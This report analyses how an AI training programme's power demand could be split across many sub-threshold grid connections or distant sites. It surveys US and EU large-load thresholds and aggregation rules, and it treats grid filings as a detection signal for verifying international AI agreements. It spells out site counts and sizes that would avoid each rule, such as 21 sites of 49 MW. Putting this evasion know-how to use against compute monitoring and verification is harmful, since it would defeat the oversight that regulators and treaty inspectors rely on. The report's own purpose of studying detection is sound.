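# Splitting AI Computing Load Across Smaller Grid Requests and Several Sites

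## What load splitting is and how much computing fits under a grid threshold

Load splitting means dividing one planned demand for electricity into several separate applications for a grid connection. This report covers load splitting for data centers that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such a data center is usually a large load, a customer big enough for a utility, grid operator or regulator to apply special rules to it. These rules begin at a threshold, often set in megawatts (MW), that differs from place to place. In Texas, the special study process starts at 75 MW of peak demand at a single site, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), a guide from the operator of the state's main grid. A builder who wants 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt (GW), can file one request far above the threshold or many requests that each stay below it. How much splitting achieves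 depends partly on how much computing fits under a threshold, which for AI training is a surprising amount.

### What a grid request is

A grid request is an application for a new or bigger electrical connection. According to RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, the customer typically starts with the local utility, and the two apply together to the transmission owner, the company that owns the high-voltage lines. Smaller loads may connect to the lower-voltage distribution network instead, but the transmission owner may still have to study them. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) gives the example of a 10 MW load on a distribution line in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. The distribution utility and the transmission owner would probably both have to study the load, and they would have to coordinate the results of the transmission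 study with MISO.

The fullest version of the interconnection process has seven stages, which Thomas and Matevosyan (2026) compiled in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* from the few American regions that have such a process. It begins with informal talks, followed by a formal application that includes the size and location of the demand, technical designs and models, the schedule on which the load will grow, and a deposit. The utility screens the project for obvious obstacles and then carries out the system impact study, the central stage, in which engineers model the grid with the new load, look for overloaded lines, voltage problems and instability, and work out which upgrades would fix them. A facilities study turns those findings into designs for substations and protective equipment. The parties then sign an agreement, build, and test.

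This process is thorough because most large customers receive firm service. The utility has to determine how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity it needs to serve the load reliably at every hour, then build whatever is missing. The process is also slow. American Transmission Company, a transmission owner cited by Kahrl and Frick, expects planning and study to take 6 to 18 months and any construction that extends a line to take 18 months to 5 years.

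### Why inspectors care about these filings

Researchers who design international agreements on AI need a way to find undeclared data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests monitoring energy use because it is directly related to computing speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes power grid analysis among its detection methods. It estimates that 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips the field commonly uses as a unit of comparison, draw about 130 MW.

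A meter shows consumption only once the machines are running, but a grid request can arrive years earlier and gives the load's location, size and growth schedule. Outsiders already use related documents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute, which tracks AI computing, uses building permits, company disclosures and satellite images to estimate what stands at each site.

The request is a noisy signal, though. The number of megawatts is not enough to identify what the machines will do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that a steady 10 MW load is visible to the utility but looks much like a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. Many of the requested facilities are also never built. Thomas and Matevosyan report over 410 GW in the Texas queue in March 2026, and The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* gives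 a higher total and raises the same doubt about how much of it is real. Some customers file several applications for a single facility because they cannot tell which will succeed. These duplicates add up to more than anyone will build, whereas in load splitting every application covers machines that the builder intends to run.

### One location or many

A builder can split a load without moving any of it by requesting several grid connections at one site, perhaps one per building. The computers still share a local network, so training runs as it would behind a single connection, and only the wiring and paperwork change. Some definitions already prevent builders from staying under a threshold this way. Thomas and Matevosyan adopt the definition written by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. It covers a group of facilities "at a single site behind one or more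 point(s) of interconnection". ERCOT's 75 MW threshold also applies to the site.

The other way to split the load is to train one model on machines at distant sites, each with its own request and quite possibly its own utility. A definition limited to a single site does not cover this arrangement, but the builder must then coordinate training between sites. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the sites then combine their updates so that the copies match again. The distance between sites makes combining the updates harder.

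In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinating organization, and "decentralised" for community projects without one. Only distributed training is relevant here, because a builder with a 1 GW plan is a coordinating organization. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances. Kryś and colleagues also describe "compute structuring", a practice similar to load splitting in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees a workload big enough to report. The workload is measured in computing rather than megawatts.

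### From megawatts to FLOP

Rules about AI models generally measure training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. Since chips differ in speed, writers often convert a mixed stock of them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total speed.

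The figures for converting power to computing come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which works through a hypothetical 10 GW training run on GB200 NVL72 racks, cabinets in which Nvidia joins 72 chips into one machine. Each rack draws 132 kilowatts (kW). Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses, for a total of 196 kW per rack. Ten gigawatts can therefore power about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. At 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per rack, the cluster reaches 1.84 × 10²² FLOP/s, which the article rounds to 2 × 10²².

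A site of 49 MW, just under a round threshold of 50, gets the same treatment:

- 49,000 kW divided by 196 kW gives 250 racks, and 250 times 72 gives 18,000 chips.
- 250 racks at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s make 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at full speed.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI assumes that 30% of full speed goes into useful training, which leaves 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
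- One hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the site performs about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Scaling down from the rounded 2 × 10²² gives 2.5 × 10²⁶ instead. The difference is due only to rounding and does not affect anything that follows.

Numerical precision matters more. Epoch AI's speed for the rack assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 8 binary digits. The chip handles such numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but with coarser rounding. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 360 petaFLOP/s (3.6 × 10¹⁷) for a rack at 16 bits and 720 at 8, but these figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised speed by letting the chip skip multiplications by zero. Large training runs rarely benefit from it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip industry, gives the speeds without sparsity as 5,000 teraFLOP/s per chip at 8 bits and 2,500 at 16, or 360 and 180 petaFLOP/s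 for a rack of 72 chips. Epoch AI's figure is therefore correct for 8-bit training, although it matches the 16-bit figure on NVIDIA's sheet. A developer who trained entirely at 16 bits would get half as much computing from the same site, about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and a run that mixed the two would fall in between.

The remaining inputs are less certain. Epoch AI has seen utilization between 17% and 55% in known training runs, which at 8 bits would put the site between 1.3 and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Overhead varies less. In Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a catalogue of 99 AI sites, total facility power is 20–50% above the power of the computing equipment. The same 49 MW would support about 280 racks at 20% overhead and about 225 at 50%.

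The site holds about 45,500 H100-equivalents, based on the 16-bit speeds in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a comparison by the cloud vendor DataCrunch. It lists 989 teraFLOP/s for an H100 and 2,500 for a GB200 chip, and the ratio is the same at 8 bits. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rule of thumb of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a fairly close estimate of 49,000.

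All of these numbers will change. Scher and Thiergart cite chip performance per watt growing about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a threshold fixed in megawatts allows about 1.6 times as much computing each year as the year before, even if nobody splits a load.

### One site against the legal lines

Two laws set thresholds based on training compute. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise, and the provider must notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and requires developers of such models to meet transparency and incident-reporting rules.

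The 49 MW site reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4 days of training and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after about 43. Training at 16 bits takes twice as long, which is still under 100 days for both thresholds. The site would fall short of 10²⁶ FLOP after 100 days only under the pessimistic combination of 16-bit training and 17% utilization. A 100-day run needs about 2 MW to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 21 MW to reach 10²⁶.

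A grid threshold of 50 MW is therefore no substitute for either legal threshold, and a developer who wanted only to reach the legal thresholds would have no reason to split its load. Splitting would not remove the legal duties either. Both laws count the operations that go into a model, wherever the machines are, so splitting can at most change what an outsider can notice.

Splitting becomes useful for larger training runs. Epoch AI's article treats xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest run up to then, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single 49 MW site would need seven months to do that much computing. Among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the outright caps on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same site would take about 14 months to reach the highest cap. One proposal would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which are far below any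 grid threshold.

### Twenty-one sites of 49 MW

Suppose a builder wants 1 GW for one training program and requests it as 49 MW connections at sites far apart. Twenty connections would provide only 980 MW, so the builder requests 21, for a total of 1,029 MW. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, this program compares with a single site and with the 10 GW example as follows.

| | One 49 MW site | 21 sites, 1,029 MW | Epoch AI's 10 GW example |
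|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 250 | 5,250 | 51,000 |
| Chips | 18,000 | 378,000 | 3.7 million |
| H100-equivalents | 45,500 | 955,000 | 9.3 million |
| Full speed at 8 bits, FLOP/s | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²² |
| FLOP in 100 days, 8 bits | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| FLOP in 100 days, 16 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |

Together the 21 sites perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the estimate for Grok 4, and they pass the 10²⁷ cap in about three weeks. Each would be among the smallest in Epoch AI's catalogue, where sites range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. The total is an upper limit because it is calculated as if the sites lost no time communicating with each other.

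## Grid size thresholds and what happens below them

The 49 MW sites in the example are just under a threshold proposed in June 2026 by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States. Other thresholds range from 500 kilowatts in the European Union to 80 MW in parts of New York. They also measure different things, so a site under one can easily exceed another. Most of them determine which organization has to study a new load. Below the threshold, this is normally the local utility, which still has to study a load of tens of megawatts before connecting it.

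### FERC's 50 MW definition

On October 23, 2025, the Department of Energy instructed FERC to write regulations for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large loads, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that the department initially proposed a lower threshold of 20 MW, while commenters suggested sizes as high as 250 MW. At 20 MW, every site in the example would count as a large load, and a builder staying below the threshold would need 53 sites of 19 MW to reach a gigawatt.

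On June 18, 2026, FERC sent separate "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority instead of writing a national rule. Each order requires the operator to explain why its existing rules are lawful or change them. Mondaq's *Accelerating Grid Access For Large Loads* reports that FERC said it chose regional reforms because they would move faster and respect differences between markets. The article adds that this approach avoided the contested question of whether FERC has authority over every connection of a large load to the transmission system.

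Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* quotes the definition of a large load that FERC suggested for these orders. The customer must be new, commercial or industrial, and located at a single site, however many connection points the site has. Its peak demand must be at least 50 MW, and it must connect at more than 69 kilovolts (kV), which in practice means the transmission network. A 60 MW data center that connects at exactly 69 kV therefore falls outside the definition. The definition also excludes co-located loads, which connect to a power plant on the customer's side of the grid connection, because FERC deals with them separately.

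This definition does not yet bind any data center. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders do not change any tariff (the rulebook of terms and charges that an operator files with FERC) or prescribe rules that an operator must adopt. Each operator may propose another definition if it can show that its alternative is just and reasonable. The states keep their authority over retail electric service and the siting of facilities.

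The orders do not cover a large part of the country. The National Law Review lists the main Texas grid, much of the Southeast and Northwest, and portions of the Southwest as outside them. RMI notes that FERC encourages utilities outside the six regions to make similar reforms but has not ordered them to.

### The grid operators' answers

The original deadline was August 17, but FERC let the operators ask for another 90 days. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, filed on November 16, as did the operators for New York, California and the central United States (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). All six operators had filed by December 1, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). FERC may accept, reject or modify these proposals.

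PJM's plan keeps FERC's threshold, defining a large load as 50 MW or more at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM would enter existing large loads in a registry that records their current level of service, and any increase above that level would need a study. The registry would give PJM a consistent list of the largest customers in its region, which it lacks today, but the list would not include any of the 49 MW sites.

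New York's grid operator, NYISO, already has lower thresholds for some connections. According to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*, NYISO currently evaluates loads above 10 MW that connect at 115 kV or higher and loads of at least 80 MW that connect at lower voltages. A 49 MW site on a 115 kV line therefore goes through NYISO's reliability study today. The proposed procedures would apply to loads of 50 MW or more, so the same site would not be covered on its own. However, NYISO would also combine demand from sites "in close proximity", meaning within two miles and two electrical buses (the junctions where lines and equipment meet) and inside the same capacity region. Two neighboring 49 MW sites could therefore count as one 98 MW load, but sites in different parts of the state would not be combined.

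Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, reports that the proposal defines large loads as those above 50 MW and computational loads as large loads with at least 25 MW of demand from information technology (IT) equipment. With the 35% allowance for cooling and electrical losses used earlier, a 49 MW site has about 36 MW of IT equipment. That is above the 25 MW threshold, but the site falls into neither category because its total load is below 50 MW.

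Crossing a threshold would affect a project's costs and public visibility as well as how it is studied. ISO New England would require large customers who want firm service to bring new power supply. MISO would publish a dashboard and NYISO would post summaries of the upgrades that large loads require, making more information about these projects public. PJM, however, offers a single 12-month study of loads and generators together. American Transmission Company's ordinary planning and study takes 6 to 18 months, so a builder who stays below 50 MW would not necessarily get an answer sooner.

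A proposal from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the operator for the Great Plains, gives a clearer financial advantage to smaller connections. SPP would limit how much of the cost of grid upgrades customers across the region share. For each new or modified delivery point, where the transmission system hands over power, the shared amount could not exceed $500,000 per megawatt of requested load or $25 million, whichever is lower. Whoever requested the load would pay the rest over as many as 40 years. Holland & Knight's figures imply the following limits:

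- One delivery point of 1,029 MW reaches the fixed limit, so the region shares at most $25 million.
- One delivery point of 49 MW has a limit of 49 × $500,000, or $24.5 million.
- Twenty-one such delivery points have a combined limit of $514.5 million.

The two limits meet at exactly 50 MW, and demand above that size adds nothing to the shared amount. A builder would get the full benefit only if all 21 sites were in SPP's region and each needed at least $24.5 million in upgrades. Small connections often need much less, so the actual benefit would probably be smaller. Even so, a formula that counts each delivery point separately would favor dispersed demand, whatever the builder's motive.

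### Texas at 75 MW

Texas has gone further than FERC by putting its threshold into law. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to set standards for connecting large customers to the ERCOT grid. A version of the bill in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets the threshold at 75 MW unless the commission finds that the bill's purposes require a lower one. The threshold applies to total demand at a single site, whether the connection is new or expanded, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A developer therefore cannot get below it by dividing one site's load among several connection points, but can by spreading the load across separate sites, since each site's demand is counted separately.

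The commission published a draft of its interconnection rule in March 2026 and adopted a softer version in September, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The final version gives projects more time to meet their deadlines for taking power and drops a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW project. The draft also required a refundable security of the same size before ERCOT would begin its study, and a customer who withdrew or reduced the project would have lost about 80% of the security.

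A builder can start below a threshold and grow past it, so expansions need separate treatment. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) lists three cases in the March draft: a new connection of at least 75 MW, an expansion that brings a site to 75 MW for the first time, and an addition of at least 75 MW to a connection that already has 75 MW. A 49 MW site could add 25 MW and remain outside the rules, but adding 26 MW would bring it under them. An 80 MW site that added 60 MW would not meet the third test, even though it would then total 140 MW. The draft therefore covered sites that grew past 75 MW in small steps, but it was more lenient about growth after that. These details come from the draft, and the adopted text now binds customers.

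ERCOT's studies use the same 75 MW threshold. In June 2026 the commission approved a new process, called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT assesses many large loads together and divides the available grid capacity among them. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves "Batch Zero" Framework That Will Provide A Pathway* reports that customers had to meet the entry conditions in July 2026, that ERCOT expects to announce their allocations in April 2027, and that a final transmission plan should follow that autumn. A load of 75 MW or more that missed the July deadlines must wait for a later batch before it can take power, while a smaller load does not have to wait for a batch.

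The 2025 ERCOT rule changes that set up the 75 MW process in Texas also contain modeling standards for loads of 25 MW or more, and the state's load forecasting rules also cover some loads below 75 MW. The grid operator can therefore hold data about a 49 MW site that it has never put through its large-load study. A 1 GW programme in Texas would need 14 sites of 74 MW to stay below the 75 MW threshold, or 42 sites of 24 MW to stay below 25 MW.

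### NERC's missing number and Europe's 500 kilowatts

NERC's single-site definition of a large load has no megawatt threshold. It covers facilities that can pose a risk to the high-voltage grid because of their demand or the way they operate. Meeting the definition does not currently require a data center to register with NERC, so none of NERC's mandatory reliability standards apply to data centers, even at 1 GW. Thomas and Matevosyan contrast this with wind farms, solar farms and other generators that connect through power electronics. One category of these generators becomes subject to NERC's standards at a combined capacity of 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly 20 MW, and 11 standards applied to it in March 2026.

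NERC is drafting registration criteria and standards for large loads in 2026. If it adopted the 20 MW scale used for generators, each site in the example would have to register separately. If it set the threshold at 50 or 75 MW, none of them would. Until NERC settles the number, its definition is of little use for judging whether splitting works.

The European Union sets a much lower threshold and asks for different information. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report their energy use and other performance measures every year. Data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection are exempt. A 2024 delegated regulation set up a European database for the reports, which publishes totals and keeps figures for individual sites confidential. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, also from 2023, sets an even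 lower threshold of 300 kW, measured by the data center's connection capacity.

A 49 MW site has more than 70 times the European threshold of 500 kW of IT power. Epoch AI's figures put each GB200 rack at about 145 kW with its supporting computing equipment, so only three racks, or 216 chips, fit below the threshold. The example's 5,250 racks would need 1,750 sites, and no builder would divide a training programme that finely just to avoid an annual report. Operators file the European report about a working data center, so it arrives much later than a grid request.

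### The thresholds compared

The table shows how each rule treats a single 49 MW site. Where a rule specifies a voltage, it appears beside the size.

| Rule or proposal | Size and voltage | Unit counted | Duty triggered | Legal status | Covers a 49 MW site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department proposal | 20 MW, transmission connection | Individual load | Federal interconnection rules | Proposed October 2025; FERC issued regional orders instead | Yes, if adopted |
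| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW or more, above 69 kV | New customer at a single site | None for the customer; operators must justify or reform their rules | Orders of June 2026; definition not binding | No |
| PJM | 50 MW or more | Single location | Registry entry and study of increases | Filed November 2026; pending | No |
| NYISO, existing | Above 10 MW at 115 kV or higher; 80 MW or more below 115 kV | New or expanded connection | Reliability study by NYISO | In force | Only at 115 kV or higher |
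| NYISO, proposed | 50 MW or more | Single site or close proximity | New study procedures | Filed November 2026; pending | Only with nearby load |
| MISO | Above 50 MW; at least 25 MW of IT for computational loads | Individual load | Reliability requirements | Proposed 2026 | No |
| Texas interconnection standards | 75 MW | Total demand at a single site | Financial security, disclosures and agreements | Adopted September 2026 | No |
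| ERCOT batch study | 75 MW or more | Large-load project | Joint study and capacity allocation | Approved June 2026 | No |
| ERCOT modeling standards | 25 MW or more | Individual load | Data for grid models | Adopted 2025 | Yes |
| NERC | No number yet | Facilities at a single site | No registration duty yet | Criteria in preparation | Undecided |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of IT power | Data center | Annual report | In force | Yes, for a site in the EU |

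The 49 MW site avoids most American large-load processes, but a builder cannot rely on one size across the country. New York's existing rules can cover a site of that size, and ERCOT may need data about it. Some parts of the country also have no regional operator to apply a threshold.

### What the local utility still has to do

A 49 MW request is hard to treat as routine because it needs far more current than an ordinary distribution line carries. In a three-phase system, the usual arrangement for large customers, power equals the square root of three times voltage times current, ignoring a small correction for how the equipment draws power. At 13.8 kV, a common voltage for local distribution in the United States, 49 MW requires about 2,050 amperes in each conductor, while an ordinary distribution line carries a few hundred. At 138 kV, the same load needs only about 205 amperes, so a customer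 of this size usually gets a high-voltage line and a substation to lower the voltage.

Whether or not a request exceeds 50 or 75 MW, the utility must choose the substation's transformers and protective equipment, and check that the lines feeding them will not overload, before it builds. If the customer wants full power even when a transformer fails, the utility also needs a second transformer, or enough spare capacity elsewhere, to carry the whole load. A customer below these thresholds must supply the same details of size, location and schedule as a larger one, because the engineers need them to design the connection. The two sides then sign an agreement on service and costs, which in some places includes price terms or a ban on splitting that the utility has written for large customers.

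Utilities historically managed all load connections themselves, regardless of size, and they still typically handle those on lower-voltage networks, according to Thomas and Matevosyan. In New York, a project below NYISO's thresholds follows the connecting utility's own procedures. A load below a regional threshold may still go through two studies, as in Kahrl and Frick's 10 MW example.

The type of utility affects how many people learn of the project. Outside the regional markets, a vertically integrated utility owns both the generation and the wires and runs the whole process from application to first power. No regional operator sees the project there, but the utility has a fairly complete record of it. A rural electric cooperative, by contrast, may have to involve its wholesale power supplier, its transmission partners and its board, because a large new customer can affect costs for every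 member. A 49 MW site could go unnoticed among the other customers of a big city's utility, but it might be the largest load a small cooperative has ever served.

### Who holds the records

Someone therefore holds each of the main records on a load even when the regional operator does not study it. For loads below a size threshold, the holder is usually the local utility.

| Record | Usual holder below a regional threshold |
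|---|---|
| Application with size, location and growth schedule | Local utility |
| Grid study and substation design | Local utility, plus the transmission owner if the load affects its lines |
| Service agreement | Local utility and customer |
| Meter readings and bills | Local utility |
| Load forecast | Local utility, which supplies forecasts to the regional operator where there is one |
| Annual energy report in the EU | Public authorities, through the national or European reporting system |

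The regional operator may still see some of the new demand, because utilities in an organized market have to coordinate their forecasts and transmission plans with it. A new 49 MW load may appear as an increase at a particular substation or within a larger total. The operator can plan for the electricity without learning who the customer is or what the machines will do. ERCOT gets more detail through its 25 MW modeling standards, but it does not learn from them that the load belongs to a larger programme.

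This arrangement already makes grid planning harder, even when no one is trying to hide anything. Thomas and Matevosyan find that utilities and regional operators share information poorly, and that separate processes at different voltage levels make the combined effect of new loads hard to see. They recommend formal information-sharing protocols, joint studies where a project affects more than one layer of the grid, and consistent treatment of duplicate requests across service territories. These reforms would mainly help engineers find overloaded equipment and speculative projects. Engineers would have little reason to study two distant loads together if the loads do not affect each other electrically.

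In the 1 GW example, as many as 21 utilities could each hold an accurate file on one 49 MW customer, listing the address, substation size and planned start date. No file would show the 1,029 MW total unless the builder disclosed it or a rule required someone to add the sites together.

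## Rules that add divided loads together

Several American states and utilities already have aggregation rules, which add separate connections or sites together before comparing the total with a threshold. Some rules count every connection at one location, some include tenants who share a building, and a few count everything one owner has connected to the same utility. Depending on the rule, the 21 sites in the example count as either 21 ordinary customers of 49 MW each or one customer of 1,029 MW.

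Where the builder puts the 21 connections also matters. They could all be on one campus, at separate sites within one utility's territory, or each in a different utility's territory.

### Counting each meter by itself

The simplest rule treats each connection as a separate customer. An older Michigan tariff from Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) requires a separate agreement for each delivery point, bills each one separately and prohibits "aggregate demands". Such a ban normally protects the utility's income, because utilities charge large customers for their highest demand as well as for energy. Two factories rarely peak at the same moment, so a charge on their combined peak would usually be lower than the total of two separate charges. Consumers Energy, another Michigan utility, offers combined billing as an option for customers with at least seven accounts in the same billing district. *Large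 Load Policy Guide* (Whited, Cherry and Schadler, 2026) reprints the Consumers Energy tariff, among others, for New Mexico's utility regulator.

A large-load threshold reverses these interests. The customer prefers to have its connections counted separately, because the total would bring heavier duties, and the utility wants to add them up. If a rule applied a 50 MW threshold to each meter, the builder could put all 21 connections on one campus and keep each one below the threshold.

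### Counting by location in Florida

Florida prevents this with section 366.043 of the Florida Statutes, *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026). A large load customer is one with an expected monthly peak of at least 50 MW "at a single location", measured as the highest average over 15 minutes. Subsection 4 forbids customers from splitting a load at one location into smaller connections to avoid that classification. The ban depends on the customer's purpose, which can be hard to prove, but the definition usually makes that proof unnecessary, because two 30 MW connections on one campus total 60 MW at a single location whatever the reason for having two. The section sets no penalty of its own for breaking the ban.

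Florida's statutory definition of a large load excludes "a load aggregated across multiple locations owned by the same customer". A builder could therefore request all 21 sites from one utility there under one name, and none of them would count as a large load.

In a colocation data center, several customers rent space in a shared building. If the total load at the location reaches 50 MW, every customer with a colocation or similar agreement there is a large load customer. Five tenants with 20 MW each would all qualify. The utility only has to know the load at the location, so a builder could not avoid this classification by dividing one campus among several companies.

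The statute does not define "location", which leaves some doubt about whether neighboring parcels count as one. Under its data center tariff, Ohio Power Company (AEP Ohio) may treat adjoining lots as one location even when a public road or utility corridor runs between them.

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), which created section 366.043, uses the same definition for water permits as for electricity prices. A data center of 50 MW or more at one location cannot get a permit to use water without a hearing, and a 49 MW site is exempt from that requirement too. The act also stops economic development agencies from extending the confidentiality period for data center plans, regardless of the data center's size. Agencies could previously keep a company's plans confidential for 12 months and then extend the period by up to 12 more.

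The act also bars utilities from knowingly serving a large load customer that is a "foreign entity". This includes companies based in a foreign country of concern, their subsidiaries, and businesses that such a country's government owns or controls. The law presumes control when someone has at least 25% of the votes or profits. Florida therefore has a test for who controls a company, but does not use it to add together the loads at a company's sites. A foreign entity could still take service at a 49 MW site, even if it had 20 more sites of that size in the state.

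### Counting everything one owner connects

I&M's Indiana terms count a customer's combined load across several sites. In July 2024 the utility asked the state regulator to approve special conditions for customers above 150 MW "at one or more aggregated premises", according to *Verified Petition of Indiana Michigan Power Company*, a legal notice in the News-Banner. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the state's consumer advocate and others then negotiated a settlement, which the regulator approved with one change in February 2025, Utility Dive reported. The final terms apply to customers with at least 70 MW at one plant or 150 MW across several premises.

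Premises of 1 MW or more can count toward the 150 MW. The company uses "reasonable discretion" to decide which ones to add together, and it may consider whether they share an owner, a parent company, local electrical equipment or common control. Whited and colleagues write in their summary that the commission defines the aggregated premises, but the tariff gives that decision to the company. Three of the 49 MW sites in I&M's Indiana territory total 147 MW, and a fourth would raise the total to 196 MW and bring the group under the terms. Three might be enough if the company reasonably expected them to grow.

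Crossing the threshold is expensive for a customer that does not use all the capacity it reserves. I&M bills an ordinary industrial customer for at least 60% of its contracted capacity, and a large load customer for at least 80%. For the whole 1,029 MW programme, that raises the minimum from 617 MW to 823 MW. The minimum contract length also rises from two years to 12, plus up to five years for the load to grow. A customer without strong credit must also provide security equal to 24 times its highest expected monthly bill, excluding fuel.

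Consumers Energy uses a more mechanical test. A customer qualifies with 100 MW at one site, or with several sites of at least 20 MW each that together reach 100 MW. The sites must belong to "the same entity" and be in the utility's service territory. Two of the example's sites total 98 MW, just below the threshold, and a third brings the total to 147 MW. Because sites under 20 MW don't count, one company could divide a gigawatt among 53 sites of 19 MW each and not qualify. I&M's 1 MW minimum largely closes this gap.

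According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's order (2025), Caroline Palmer, a witness for environmental and consumer groups, contested the threshold and recommended 50 MW because the largest existing customer on the same rate used only 28 MW. If 50 MW had also become the limit for combined sites, two 49 MW sites together would have exceeded it. Commission staff persuaded Consumers Energy to apply the terms to any large customer instead of only to data centers, so the utility does not have to decide what a building is for.

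AEP Ohio has a lower threshold and the broadest language on ownership. Its tariff applies to data centers above 25 MW, whether at a single location or in total across its territory, so each 49 MW site is already covered. The company then adds the new loads of affiliated and commonly owned companies to calculate the minimum demand for which they must pay:

- For a total between 25 and 75 MW, the minimum is 15 MW plus 85% of everything above 25 MW. A single 49 MW site owes 15 + 0.85 × 24, or 35.4 MW.
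- Twenty-one such sites, if each stood alone, would owe 21 × 35.4, or about 743 MW.
- For a total above 75 MW, the minimum is 57.5 MW plus everything above 75 MW, but no more than 85% of the total. The combined programme reaches that cap and owes 0.85 × 1,029, or about 875 MW.

Adding the sites together therefore raises the minimum by about 131 MW. The difference matters mostly for capacity that the customer reserves but never uses, because a site that has run at full load owes 85% of its recent peak anyway. To apply the formula, AEP Ohio must keep a running total for each group of affiliated companies, in the order their sites start taking power. This list would be useful to an inspector looking for a divided programme.

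Another Indiana definition adds customers together regardless of who owns them. The Indiana Code's *Large load customer* (2026) covers a single customer or up to four customers of one utility whose combined new demand exceeds 150 MW, or 5% of the utility's average peak if that is lower. Four 49 MW customers would meet the demand requirement, but the definition has other requirements, including a planned investment of more than $500 million. The definition is in a chapter on faster approval of plans for new generation. Grouping customers there presumably helps a utility show that it needs more supply, but it does not establish that the customers are related.

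The table compares the main approaches. The first row assumes a 50 MW threshold, since I&M's older Michigan tariff is only a billing rule.

| What the rule adds | Example | 21 connections on one campus | 21 separate sites, one utility | 21 sites, 21 utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each meter stands alone | Older I&M tariff in Michigan | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One customer's load at a location | FERC's suggested definition; Texas | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
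| All tenants' load at a location | Florida | Covered, even with several tenants | Not covered | Not covered |
| One entity's sites of 20 MW or more | Consumers Energy | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Premises of 1 MW or more with common ownership or control | I&M in Indiana | Covered | Covered if I&M chooses to add them | Not covered |
| Affiliates' data centers across a territory | AEP Ohio | Covered | Covered, with one total | Each site covered, but no total |

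Only a low threshold helps in the right-hand column. Dominion Energy's new rate in Virginia, which takes effect in January 2027, also starts at 25 MW for customers with steady demand, so it would probably cover a single 49 MW data center.

### Rules written to protect other customers

All of these provisions deal with money. A utility may build substations, lines and power plants for a data center that arrives late, uses less power than it promised or closes early, and other customers may then have to pay the remaining cost. In the Michigan case, Consumers Energy reported more than 15 GW of data center inquiries, while another witness put the company's entire peak demand at 7 GW. That witness also cited an estimate of $730–780 million for the transmission upgrades needed to serve the 2.65 GW of new load that the company considered probable. Long contracts, minimum bills and exit fees make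 the new customer carry more of that risk.

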